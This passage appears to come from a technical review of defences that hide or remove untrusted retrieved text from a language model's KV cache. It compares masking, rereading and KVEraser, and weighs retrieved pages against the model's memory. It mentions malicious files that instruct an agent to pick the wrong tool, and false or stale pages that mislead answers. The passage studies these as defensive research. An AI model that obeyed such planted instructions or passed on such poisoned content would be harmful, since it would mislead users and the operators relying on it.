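A cache-level filter first has to record which entries came from which source. This is easy because the software assembles the input, so it can record, for example, that tokens 1 to 900 came from a hospital's drug guideline and tokens 901 to 2,400 from a blog post. *CausalArmor* (2026), a defence against planted instructions, similarly separates an AI agent's own policies from untrusted text and treats each tool result as one unit. A filter that protects vetted documents would need a finer distinction, since the guideline might also arrive as a tool result.

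The filter then gives each source a score, which could come from a conflict probe, a text filter or the page's address. *MIRAGE* (2026), a system for writing long answers from retrieved text, gives encyclopaedias a trust score of 0.90, government and university sites 0.80, major news outlets 0.70, ordinary commercial sites 0.50 and forums 0.20. It gives these scores half weight and doesn't let them override agreement among several sources. Its rules match fragments of the address, so an unreliable site with "wiki" in its name might score as well as Wikipedia.

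Next, the filter acts on the cache entries of low-scoring sources. *Masking* sets the entries' attention scores to minus infinity, which reduces their share of attention to zero but leaves them in memory. Deleting the entries also frees the memory. A filter can also alter the entries or lower their attention scores without removing them. The model then writes its answer using the filtered cache.

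The table shows the effect on one attention head, with one cache entry per source for simplicity. Exponentiating the scores 2, 3 and 0 gives about 7.39, 20.09 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 28.48, gives the shares in the second row. The rounded shares add up to slightly more than one.

| | Vetted passage | Web page | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Share of attention, nothing changed | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
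| Share if the filter lowers the page's score by 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Share if the filter masks the page | 0.88 | 0 | 0.12 |

Masking the page makes the vetted passage the head's main source. But it also more than triples the question's share of the head's attention, from 0.035 to 0.119. The head now draws more heavily on the question's cache entry, which may already contain some of the page's content if the question came after the page in the input.

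### What remains after a page is hidden

*KV-Repurpose* (2026), a testbed for reusing caches, reports an accidental finding that a passage's cache entries can contain information from the text before it. A model read a family name followed by a passage, and only the passage's entries were saved. When a model later used those entries to answer a question about the passage, it occasionally produced the family name, even though the name had never been in the saved segment. *ReToken* (2026) describes the same effect in models that read images, where the stored entries for one image contain information from earlier ones.

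Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, changed a single field in a prompt and found that the field's own cache entries, its keys and values, accounted for less than 1 percent of the decision that the field determined. While reading the prompt, the model had already stored the conclusion in the entries of later tokens. Editing only the field's entries had no effect when the model answered immediately. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning first, the same edit restored the right decision every time, perhaps because reasoning made the model attend to the field again. A web page contains far more text than one field, so its own entries may have more influence on the decision.

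In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models 600 short histories in which a later record replaced an earlier one. One history first names Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, as the creator of the character Abe Sapien, and an update then names Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. They asked the models who employs the creator now and who employed the creator according to the earlier records. They compared hiding the old record with deleting it and recomputing the cache from the remaining text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

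| Model | Current question: all visible | Old record masked | Deleted and recomputed | Past question: all visible | Old record masked | Deleted and recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 81.2 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 74.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2 | 63.9 | 70.6 | 85.8 | 80.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8 | 83.2 | 92.8 | 97.0 | 82.3 | 41.3 |

With the old record masked, the models still answered 74 to 82 percent of the questions that depended on it. This is useful for a system that has to remember the past, but if the record had been a false web page, much of its influence would have survived the filter. Recomputation removed more of the record's influence and gave better answers to the current questions. The models could still answer some questions about the past, probably in part because the name they needed remained elsewhere in the text in 520 of the 600 cases.

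Deleting text also shifts the position of everything after it, which might have affected the results. To check this, Zhou and colleagues recomputed the later entries without moving them, and past answers fell by a similar amount. Moving the stored entries without recomputing them had almost no effect. The old record therefore influenced answers through the contents of the later entries.

### Keeping the sources apart

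A model can avoid mixing sources if it reads each one separately. An early example is Sparse RAG, the method in *Accelerating Inference of Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Sparse Context Selection* (2024). It encodes the retrieved documents in parallel, identifies the relevant ones, and lets the model attend only to those while it writes. Because each document is encoded separately, an excluded document doesn't affect the encoding of the others. The method selects for relevance rather than accuracy, and it requires extra model training.

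Reading documents separately can make a model's answers worse, because a model often needs one document to understand another. *SAFE-KV* (Zhang, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen2.5-7B. It encoded each document with only the instructions before it, joined the resulting caches, and compared the model's answers with those it gave after reading everything in order. The test used 500 questions from each of two collections that require facts from several documents. The answers matched on 47.2 percent of questions from the first collection and 37.8 percent from the second. In the first, 241 of the 264 changed answers were wrong, and in the second, 272 of 311 were, although the model had also answered some of these questions incorrectly when it read everything in order.

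The number of documents matters. In a simpler test with one relevant document, joining separate caches changed no answers with up to four documents but did change some with sixteen. *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* (2026) suggests why the damage grows. Its model of the problem is

(1 − *R*)/*R* = *c*₀ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ,

where *R* is the share of answers that survive the reuse of separate caches, *w*ⱼ is the damage from irrelevant document *j*, and *c*₀ is what remains after repairing all the irrelevant documents. Suppose *c*₀ is 0.1 and nine irrelevant documents each add 0.1. Then *R* is 50 percent. Repairing one document raises it to only 53 percent, while repairing all nine raises it to 91 percent. The experiments show a similar pattern. Repairing every irrelevant document recovered 41 to 73 percent of the loss on three collections, but repairing a single one made a statistically significant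 difference in only two of 24 cases.

*Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) tries to keep the advantage of separate caches by combining evidence from them while the model writes, instead of joining them beforehand. A source filter could use this method to drop one document without affecting the stored entries of another, but the model would still need to connect facts across the remaining documents.

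### Rereading everything after the deleted page

The exact way to remove a page is to keep the cache up to where the page begins and have the model reprocess everything after the page. The result is the same as if the page had never been there.

Zhang's experiments show why a smaller repair often fails. In a cache of separately encoded documents, re-encoding only the selected document raised the share of unchanged answers from 35 to just 38 percent on 100 questions, because the later documents still had entries computed without it. Re-encoding the selected document and everything after it raised the share to between 98 and 100 percent in the main tests, but the model had to reread about 93 to 95 percent of the text. This saved so little time that Zhang's rule for choosing between repair and ordinary reading selected ordinary reading in every timing test.

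He counts an answer as preserved if it matches what the model says after ordinary reading, even if that answer is wrong. This standard is sensible for a method meant to save time, but a filter should change an answer that a bad page caused. A high score on his measure therefore doesn't show that a method prevents distortion.

How much the model has to reread depends on the bad page's position. If the page comes last, just before a short question, the model only has to reread the question, but if it is the first of ten pages, the model has to reread the other nine as well. Software could therefore reduce rereading by putting vetted documents first and the least trusted pages last. That order might also improve the answers, since Yang and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to the first piece of evidence.

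### KVEraser's local correction

*KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to remove a passage's influence without reprocessing the text after it. The method keeps all the later cache entries, although these still contain traces of the passage. It replaces the passage's own entries with the same number of new ones, which a trained component generates to offset those traces.

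The one-head example shows the idea. Suppose the question's value still leans towards the page's answer by 0.5 on some scale, and a replacement entry receives a 0.10 share of attention. The question's share is then about 0.107, so it contributes 0.107 × 0.5, or 0.054, in favour of the page. A value of −0.54 in the replacement entry would cancel this. Li and colleagues use similar reasoning only as an intuition. In practice, they train the component on the model's final answers by minimising

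*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*a*ₜ | edited cache, question, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁),

where *a*ₜ is token *t* of the answer the same model gives when the passage is absent from the input. The loss is small when the edited cache makes that answer likely.

The trained component is an adapter, a set of extra weights equal to about 0.6 percent of the model's own. The software turns it on to generate the replacement entries and off before the model answers. The adapter uses the unwanted passage and the text before it, but not the question, so one edited cache can work for many questions.

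KVEraser's main advantage is speed. To encode *L* new tokens after a prefix of *P* tokens, each attention head makes *LP* + *L*(*L* + 1)/2 comparisons. Suppose a 100-token passage has 1,000 tokens before it and 10,000 after it. KVEraser needs about 105,000 comparisons per head to replace the passage, while re-encoding the later text needs about 60 million. The difference in total response time is smaller, because the model still has to process the question and generate the answer with either method.

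Training had two stages. For the first, the researchers built 80,000 examples by inserting a 100-token chunk of Wikipedia text into a long Wikipedia document, choosing chunks similar to the document's first sentence. The model then had to give the text before or after a given phrase. If the phrase was next to the inserted chunk, the model had to answer as if the chunk weren't there. If the phrase was elsewhere, the model had to retrieve text that the edit should have left alone. The second stage used about 11,500 examples of the three tasks in the main tests.

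### What KVEraser achieved

In the first test, which is artificial, the researchers hid two numbers with the same label in a long text, erased the earlier one, and asked for the number with that label. With Qwen3-8B, KVEraser answered almost perfectly in texts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, matching full rereading. From the shortest to the longest texts, its response time rose by 29.6 percent, compared with a 17.6-fold rise for rereading. These times exclude the first reading of the text. At 32,000 tokens, KVEraser also used 11.4 percent less peak graphics memory.

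The second test began with 822 questions from three collections that the adapter hadn't seen in training. The model answered each question correctly from a long document, but wrongly after the researchers inserted a 100-token distractor, a real passage from Wikipedia. The third test had 100 tasks in which a malicious file contained instructions for an AI agent to choose the wrong tool. For each method meant to remove the unwanted text, the table gives the percentage of right answers after its use, calculated from the paper's counts of failures.

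| Method | Distracting passages | Malicious files |
|---|---|---|
| KVEraser | 89 | 86 |
| Reread the first 15 percent of the later text | 80 | 42 |
| Reread the last 15 percent of the later text | 60 | 55 |
| Delete the entries and close the gap | 60 | 28 |
| Tell the model to ignore the text | 24 | 62 |

Rereading all the later text was more accurate than any of these methods, but took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long as KVEraser on the questions and 10.7 times as long on the tool tasks.

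Simple deletion recovered 60 percent of the answers in the second test, so removing a page's entries can undo much of its effect in natural text. But in the artificial test with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, simple deletion produced the right answer at most 3 percent of the time at any length, while KVEraser produced it every time.

The instruction to ignore the text may have done so badly on the questions because it quoted the distracting passage in full just before the question. The model did much better in the tool test, where the instruction described the file without quoting it. Li reports in *Models Take Notes at Prefill* that adding a prominent correction can change a decision stored in later entries. Unlike an instruction to forget, a correction supplies the new fact, so telling the model what is true may work better than telling it what to disregard.

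With KVEraser, the model answered 94 of the 822 questions incorrectly, and about 46 of those answers came from the distractor. With the next-best method, rereading the start of the later text, it answered 165 incorrectly, about 60 of them from the distractor. Most of KVEraser's advantage therefore came from fewer incomplete or unrelated answers, and it was only slightly better at stopping the model from using the distractor.

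The distractors also weren't necessarily false. One typical passage discussed another actor in the film the question was about, so the test resembles the experiments with accurate pages about a related question. Li and colleagues mention stale tool results and outdated facts as reasons for building KVEraser, but none of the tests uses either.

The questions also don't test whether the method protects the knowledge in a model's weights. The model had to answer from the rest of the document, and the artificial test used random numbers so that the model couldn't answer from memory. A test of distortion would use questions that the model answers correctly without any text.

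Someone also has to specify which passage KVEraser should remove. It has removed only one continuous passage at a time, in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. In a separate test with about 150 questions, accuracy fell slowly as passages grew longer, from 80.4 percent at 100 tokens to 77.8 percent at 1,000. Many web pages are longer than 1,000 tokens, and a search may return several bad ones.

### Hiding too much, or the wrong thing

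Even a filter that hides the right source can remove something the answer needs. In another experiment from *Positions Are Not Facts*, an earlier record gave a duration of 12 hours, and a later one changed the number to 18 but referred back to the earlier record for the unit. With both records visible, each of eight models gave complete answers to at least 59 of 60 such questions. Hiding the earlier record made all eight favour the new number more strongly, but six gave fewer complete answers. Some left out the unit or gave the wrong one, while others gave the right quantity but kept writing. Hiding only the old number kept all 60 answers correct in every model.

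How much text is hidden also matters in longer documents. Zhou and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B about the revision histories of Wikipedia articles. The model gave complete answers to 68.3 percent of the questions with every version visible, 14.1 percent with all but the last version hidden, and 66.2 percent with only the passages that editors had replaced or deleted hidden. Most of the questions were about earlier versions or changes between versions, so hiding whole versions was bound to lower the score. But a misleading web page may also contain mostly good information around one wrong figure. To keep the good information, a filter would have to locate the figure instead of scoring the whole page.

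Whether masking helps also depends on whether the old text had misled the model. In histories of 39,000 to 80,000 tokens with many updated facts, masking outdated records raised Gemma 4 26B's rate of complete answers from 29.5 to 49.6 percent but lowered Qwen3.8-27B's from 90.1 to 80.4 percent. Gemma had often given outdated answers, and masking corrected many of them. Qwen had rarely given outdated answers, and with the old records hidden, it often kept rechecking the remaining ones until it reached the limit on its answer's length. Both models scored higher when they reread the text without the old records, with Gemma at 71.3 percent and Qwen at 95.2 percent.

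In these experiments, the software was mostly told which records to hide. When text detectors chose which records to hide for 116 naturally occurring changes of answer, none of 14 comparisons showed a clear advantage over hiding the same share at random. Two of the detectors had made no mistakes on 300 artificial cases. This is the most direct evidence on a filter that both finds and hides outdated text. It is discouraging, although better detectors or more selective hiding might change the result.

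### Attention measures relevance, not truth

Attention determines how much each page contributes to the answer, so it might seem a good basis for scoring sources. Tan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use it in *QRAE* to choose which search results an agent should keep. They first look for attention heads that focus on the answer when it appears in retrieved text. The model then reads a batch of search snippets twice, once with the question and once without. For each token, the software records how much more attention these heads give it when the question is present.

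The score measures how evenly this extra attention spreads across the snippet. If *p*ᵢ is token *i*'s share of it and the snippet has *n* tokens, then

score = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *n*,

averaged over the chosen heads. With four tokens, equal shares give a score of 1, and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 0.68. If one token receives all the extra attention, the score is 0. The reasoning is that a useful statement usually spreads information over several words, such as a name, a relation and a date, while an accidental match may involve only one.

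QRAE scores snippets before they enter a search agent's working context, so a rejected snippet leaves no trace in the cache the agent uses to answer. With DeepDiver-7B, a model designed for research tasks, QRAE raised success on the BrowseComp-Plus test from 13.8 to 17.2 percent and cut the text processed per task from about 177,000 to 54,000 tokens. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, success rose from 79.6 to 82.2 percent.

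But a false statement could score as highly as a true one, because a sentence naming the wrong director still contains a film, a relation and a name. QRAE also has no minimum score, so by default it keeps the top half of each batch even if every snippet is misleading. It never removes a snippet it has accepted.

The word "cache" can also mean a store of text that doesn't edit a model's keys and values. QRAE's "candidate cache" stores the text of rejected snippets for later use. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes one that stores answers, lists of web addresses and downloaded pages to avoid repeating searches.

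### Why cache compression is not a filter

Many systems already delete KV-cache entries, but they do so to save memory and produce answers faster rather than to prevent distortion. *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, gives these two aims. The cache grows with the length of the text, and a model with 70 billion parameters may need up to 330 gigabytes for eight long texts at once, according to *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

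A typical compression method calculates the average attention each cache entry receives from recent tokens, then deletes the entries with the lowest averages. In the one-head example, it would delete the vetted passage, which has a share of 0.26, before the web page, which has 0.71. Compression can therefore remove the text that would have corrected the model while keeping the text that is misleading it.

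Averaging can also give a low score to an entry that matters only occasionally. Suppose a safety rule ends with an exception for one type of container. The exception scores 0.01 for 31 of the 32 most recent tokens and 0.50 for the other, which averages about 0.025. A routine phrase that scores 0.03 every time has a higher average, so the method deletes the exception first. If the model later writes about that container in its answer, it can no longer use the exception.

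Feng and colleagues found large drops of this kind. In one summary written by Llama-3.1-8B, half the cache, chosen by its importance to a single earlier token, retained 92 percent of the total importance on average but only 34 percent at the worst moment. Averaging importance over 32 tokens didn't raise the worst value, which was 33 percent. Their method, DefensiveKV, uses each entry's highest observed score instead of its average, and it raised the worst value to 61 percent. In the container example, it would keep the exception. With 20 percent of the cache retained, answer quality fell by 4.8 percent under DefensiveKV, compared with 11.1 percent under the best earlier method. DefensiveKV makes compression safer, but a false page that receives strong attention even once would also get a high score.

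### Compared with filtering text

A text filter can remove a page before the model reads it, which leaves nothing in the cache to correct. If there is already reason to distrust the page at that point, editing the cache offers no obvious benefit. Cache editing becomes useful when the reason appears later. For example, a long-running agent may find a better source after an hour of work, or a company may have saved the cache of a document that turns out to be wrong. A probe that reads hidden states also can't run until the model has processed the page.

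The table compares the main options for removing one page.

| Method | Extra work | Access needed | What a log can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the text first | Usually one or more extra model calls | None, for most methods | The pages removed and any stated reasons | Many tests with planted pages, some among real search results |
| Mask the cache entries | Very little, once the page is known | The model's cache | The pages hidden, but not their remaining influence | Updates to facts in supplied histories |
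| Reread the later text | Grows with the amount of text after the page | None, if the user resends the input without the page | The pages removed | Exact removal by design |
| KVEraser | Depends mainly on the length of the removed text and what precedes it | The cache and a trained adapter | The passage removed; the replacement entries are unreadable | Distracting Wikipedia passages and malicious files |

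Masking is quick, but choosing what to mask takes time. Zhou and colleagues timed one detected update followed by ten requests, using histories of about 6,000 tokens. Across five models, the sequence took 0.47 to 1.87 seconds longer with the old record masked than with it visible. Detection alone took 0.61 to 0.69 seconds, and changes in answer length explained most of the rest. A slow text filter would be just as slow if it supplied the scores for a cache filter.

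Customers of closed commercial models normally can't edit the cache, just as they normally can't use steering. Even with full access, some newer models are harder to filter. Only some of Qwen3.8-27B's layers use ordinary attention, and the others combine everything read so far into a running state, with no separate entries for a page. When Zhou and colleagues masked records in this model, the running states did not change.

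Text filters are also easier to inspect, because a person can read the rejected text and dispute the decision. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes one that marks each search result "KEEP" or "DROP" after checking whether its text contains information from after a chosen date. It doesn't rely on the page's stated date, since websites often update old articles. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) describes another that compares documents with each other and with the model's own knowledge. A cache filter could save the full pages it hides for the same kind of review, but this record wouldn't show how much of a hidden page's content remained in later entries.

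That residue also limits the shortcut for RAGuard. Masking pages one at a time would avoid most of the rereading, but a masked page could still influence the answer through the text after it. The test would therefore tend to underestimate the influence of pages near the start of the input, because more text follows them.

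## When should the web page win?

A filter protects what a model already knows, but that knowledge goes out of date, and many researchers are trying to make models follow retrieved text more closely. *ContextFocus* (Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose training ended before Brian Niccol became chief executive of Starbucks. When asked who runs the company, the model may name a previous chief executive even if a text in its input names Niccol. A filter that hid this text because it contradicted the model would guarantee that mistake.

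Models often give outdated answers without a web page to draw on. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) covers 18 facts that change, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, gave the answer that was current when their training data ended for only 4 percent of prompts, and gave an answer that had been correct earlier for 81 percent. This may be because earlier Games, for example, appear in more of the training data.

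Sometimes a model's weights contain the newer fact, but the model answers with the older one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines outdated answers from four open-weight models in cases where another prompt could produce the newer fact. Putting a date before the question recovered that fact in 61 to 81 percent of those cases. But no prompt can recover an event that happened after training ended, so the model depends on the web page for recent news.

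### Making a model follow the text

Like Lou and colleagues' method, ContextFocus steers hidden states, but it always steers them towards the text. Anand and colleagues derive the steering direction by comparing 1,501 questions asked alone with the same questions accompanied by a passage and an instruction to answer from it.

On the simplest questions in ConFiQA, where the passages contain altered facts, steering raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that matched the passage from 35.3 to 70.9 percent. The share that matched its memory fell from 32.3 to 9.3 percent. When the researchers instead changed the prompt, presenting the passage as something "Bob said" and asking for the answer in Bob's opinion, 70.4 percent of answers matched the passage. Using both methods raised this to 77.5 percent. On one set of multi-step questions, however, adding the prompt lowered the steered model's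 score from 54.5 to 48.9 percent, although Anand and colleagues describe the methods as complementary.

These gains, like ProbeRAG's results on the same test, come from following false passages, so they don't show that the method corrects outdated knowledge. For example, Llama correctly named James Horner as the composer of the *Titanic* score despite a passage crediting John Williams, but with steering it named Williams.

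Models may also need less encouragement to follow web pages than the Starbucks example suggests. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) compares current and outdated documents that share a format and differ only in what they recommend and whether the recommendation still holds. Models almost always followed the current documents, but outdated ones could overturn correct answers that the same models gave without retrieval. This suggests that choosing between pages is harder for models than following them, and that pushing models towards all retrieved text would not help them choose.

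### The break-even point for a filter

Consider conflicts in which either the page or the model's memory is right, but not both. Assume the model follows every page it reads and answers from memory if a filter removes the page. Let *b* be the share of these conflicts in which the page is wrong, *r* the share of wrong pages that the filter removes, and *f* the share of right pages that it removes.

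Without the filter, the model is right whenever the page is, so its accuracy is 1 − *b*. With the filter, it is right when the filter removes a wrong page or keeps a right one:

accuracy with the filter = *br* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*).

Subtracting 1 − *b* leaves a gain of *br* − (1 − *b*)*f*. The filter therefore helps only if

*b*/(1 − *b*) > *f*/*r*.

Suppose a filter removes 90 percent of wrong pages and 10 percent of right ones. In the Astute RAG experiment, Claude's memory was right in 47.4 percent of conflicts. If *b* has that value, the filter raises accuracy from 52.6 to 90 percent. If *b* is 5 percent, the filter lowers accuracy from 95 to 90 percent. It improves accuracy only when *b* is above 10 percent.

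Kale's results for Haiku fall almost exactly there. Search made 33 right answers wrong and 295 wrong answers right, so *b* was about 10 percent. The filter would save about 30 of the 33 lost answers but lose about 30 of the 295 corrections. A more cautious filter that caught only 60 percent of the wrong pages and removed 2 percent of the right ones would save about 20 answers and lose 6. On ordinary searches like Kale's, keeping the right pages can matter more than catching every wrong one.

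The formula leaves out several things. A filter adds nothing by removing a false page that the model would have rejected anyway, as models already do with some. When the page and the model are both wrong, removing the page can't produce the right answer. A search also returns several pages, so another may supply a fact that the filter removed. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful, while an operator may care more about a planted falsehood in a medical answer than about a missed update.

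It is also easy to underestimate *f*, because it covers only accurate pages that contradict the model. A filter that compares pages with the model's memory could keep nearly all accurate pages in an ordinary test and still remove most of those that would have corrected a mistake.

Facts that changed after training are the extreme case. The model's memory of them is out of date, so whenever only one of the page and the memory is right, it is the page. Then *b* is zero, and removing pages can only lower accuracy. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of why models fail to use evidence that a search has found, has suitable questions for testing a filter on such facts. It uses 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any of the models it tests. For 223 of them, every model can open pages from the same ten search results. In some questions, the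 model has to judge whether a statement containing either the current or the outdated value is accurate. Running these questions with and without a filter would show how many valid updates the filter blocks.

### When a false alarm costs less

A system can also respond to a suspected conflict without removing the page. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, give the model three scores: how closely the page matches the question's subject, how consistent it is factually, and whether the model could answer unaided. They write the resulting error rate as

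error = (1 − *ρ*)[(1 − *γ*)*ε* + *γβ*] + *ρ*[(1 − *α*)*β* + *αζ*].

Here *ρ* is the share of questions with bad retrieved text, *α* the share of bad texts that the detector misses, and *γ* the share of good texts that it flags. The model's error rate is *ε* when the text is good and unflagged, *ζ* when it is bad and unflagged, and *β* when it is flagged.

Suppose *ρ* is 5 percent, *α* and *γ* are both 10 percent, *ε* is 5 percent and *ζ* is 100 percent. Without a detector, the error rate is 9.8 percent. If the model handles flagged text well, so that *β* is 10 percent, the detector lowers the error rate to 6.2 percent. If *β* is 50 percent, the detector raises the error rate to 11.8 percent. When bad text is rare, most flagged text is good, so a detector is worth having only if the model can still answer well after a false alarm.

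Ye and colleagues report that their method reduced the rate at which misleading text overrode what the model knew by 29.3 percentage points compared with prompting. It did much worse when other researchers retrained it for a separate test. It scored 17.0, while a plain prompt scored 27.5, on a scale that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. The released code did not include the trained model or its training data, so the retraining may explain part of the difference.

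### Weighing the page against memory

That retest comes from *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026), which argues against any fixed rule for settling conflicts. The accuracies with and without the filter, plotted against *b*, are two straight lines that cross at the break-even point. A system with a good estimate of *b* could therefore apply the filter only when it raises accuracy. More generally, Pham Van and Tran prove that the best attainable score at each level of page reliability is at least as high as a fixed rule's, and usually higher.

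The size of a disagreement between a web page and a model can't settle which should win. AdaCAD, an earlier method, gives retrieved text more influence the further it moves the model's predictions. When the text was wrong, AdaCAD's average weight was about 0.37 whether or not the model could answer correctly by itself. On questions the model could answer, wrong text led AdaCAD to a wrong answer 70 percent of the time. With a plain prompt, the figure was 20 percent, and the model abstained more often.

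Their own system first has the model write short factual notes related to the question and the retrieved facts. It does this six times, because a model's output tends to vary more when it is guessing. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true, and the software attaches a phrase such as "I am confident" or "I believe". The model then reads the notes with the full retrieved text and reports what the text supports separately from its own knowledge.

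A second trained component, the selector, estimates the probability *P* that each candidate answer is right. The operator supplies *π*, an estimate of how often the retrieved text is right when it gives an answer. For candidates taken from the text, the software computes

logit *P*′ = logit *P* + logit *π* − logit *π*₀, where logit *p* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

and *π*₀ is the value during training, 0.25. Suppose an answer from the text starts with a 40 percent chance of being right. Setting *π* to 0.9 raises this to about 95 percent, and setting it to 0.1 lowers it to about 18 percent. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability exceeds one half, and otherwise abstains.

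To test the system, Pham Van and Tran built GRACE, which pairs each question with four sets of facts from Wikidata: one with the right facts, one missing a necessary fact, one with a wrong answer, and one with both right and wrong answers. The table gives scores for the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, again as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Method | Right facts | Wrong answer supplied | All four versions |
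|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 70.5 | −63.9 | 22.6 |
| Astute RAG | 40.1 | −8.4 | 21.7 |
| Memory only | 1.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Weighing, with *π* = 0.25 | 64.3 | 17.9 | 45.3 |

Weighing lowered the score by six points when the facts were right but raised it by more than 80 when they were wrong. The margin was smaller with Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 35.0 overall with weighing and 27.5 with the plain prompt. Both results probably overstate the system's performance, because its trained components learned from similar GRACE questions.

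ClashEval's altered documents were a harder test, and 89 percent of them contained errors. Qwen scored −22.5 with weighing and −53.9 with a plain prompt. Astute RAG scored about the same as weighing overall, but weighing did much better on unaltered documents (83.2 against 57.8) and slightly worse on altered ones. With Llama, a method that ignored the documents scored −9.5, well above the −29.1 for weighing, mainly because it declined to answer 62 percent of the questions. The selector had learned from Wikidata facts and was badly overconfident on these passages.

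The system did worst where the model's memory was unreliable. On GRACE questions about organisations, such as who owns or leads one, weighing lowered Qwen's score by 16.1 points when the retrieved facts were right. The size of this loss is uncertain because only 56 questions were of this type, but the cause is consistent with the Starbucks example, since the model sometimes relied on an outdated memory instead of a current fact. Qwen answered 60 percent of the questions about housing law wrongly from memory, and on these questions weighing scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the plain prompt. Raising *π* to 0.99 recovered most of the difference.

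Pham Van and Tran suggest setting *π* to 0.25 for unverified text, 0.5 for mostly reliable text and 0.9 or more for curated text. But they have no method for estimating *π* from ordinary traffic, and one value for a whole website can't suit every question. A news site may be less reliable than the model about a famous date but far more reliable about a resignation that happened yesterday.

One of their failed designs shows a risk of filtering. The model checked each retrieved fact, and they deleted the ones it rejected. The check ranked true facts above false ones fairly well (AUC 0.875), but the answers were no better than after random deletion. Deleting a false fact also removed the relation it expressed, and the model often concluded that it had too little information. Zhou and colleagues found something similar with detectors that chose which outdated records to hide.

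### Choosing a policy for the question

An operator has five basic options when a page and the model disagree.

| Policy | Where it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer memory | Stable, well-known facts and unvetted pages | The model rejects valid corrections |
| Prefer the page | Facts that may have changed, with a current page, or vetted documents | The model repeats the page's errors |
| Weigh both | Subjects the model knows, with pages of mixed quality | The estimate of reliability doesn't fit the question |
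| Show the disagreement | Disputed matters, or conflicts with no clear winner | Readers ignore the warning or can't judge the sources |
| Abstain | Costly mistakes and no reliable source | The user gets no answer when one was available |

Augenstein distinguishes between stable facts, facts that change over time, and disputed facts. For a stable, famous fact, such as who wrote *The Double Helix*, preferring memory is reasonable, and a filter that compares pages with memory carries little risk. For obscure stable facts, weighing the page against memory is safer, because the model may never have learned them. Agreement between repeated answers helps identify what a model knows, but it isn't proof. In one of Pham Van and Tran's cases, all six runs named the wrong doctoral adviser for Richard Dawkins.

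When a fact changes over time, a current web page should normally override the model's memory. An outdated page can be worse than the model's memory if the fact changed before training ended. *Stale-Document Poisoning* tests whether models take this into account by showing them the same document with two evaluation dates, one when its advice was valid and one after newer advice had replaced it. The *applicability gap* is the rate at which a model gives the old answer on the earlier date minus the rate on the later one. A model that gave the old answer 95 percent of the time on the earlier date and 90 percent on the later one would have a gap of five points and would be almost ignoring the date. Software can help by telling the model today's date and ranking pages by recency.

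On disputed questions, such as whether to avoid dairy with a cold, picking one side hides information the user needs. Pham Van and Tran's system can present both sides. When the retrieved facts included a wrong answer, Qwen flagged a conflict 76.9 percent of the time, and the share of questions it answered wrongly without a warning fell from 69.2 to 11.1 percent. But it also flagged 12.7 percent of cases where the facts were right, so where wrong text is rare, most warnings would be false alarms and users might learn to ignore them. Pham Van and Tran did not test how people respond to the warnings.

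Abstaining makes the most sense when a wrong answer is dangerous, as with a drug dose. On ClashEval, Qwen could answer 93 percent of the questions while keeping its error rate at or below 5 percent when every document was accurate. When one document in ten contained an error, it could answer only 16 percent within that limit. Pham Van and Tran conclude that their method isn't reliable enough for medical or legal decisions. For these decisions, an operator with a vetted guideline can have the model answer from it and abstain when it doesn't cover the question.
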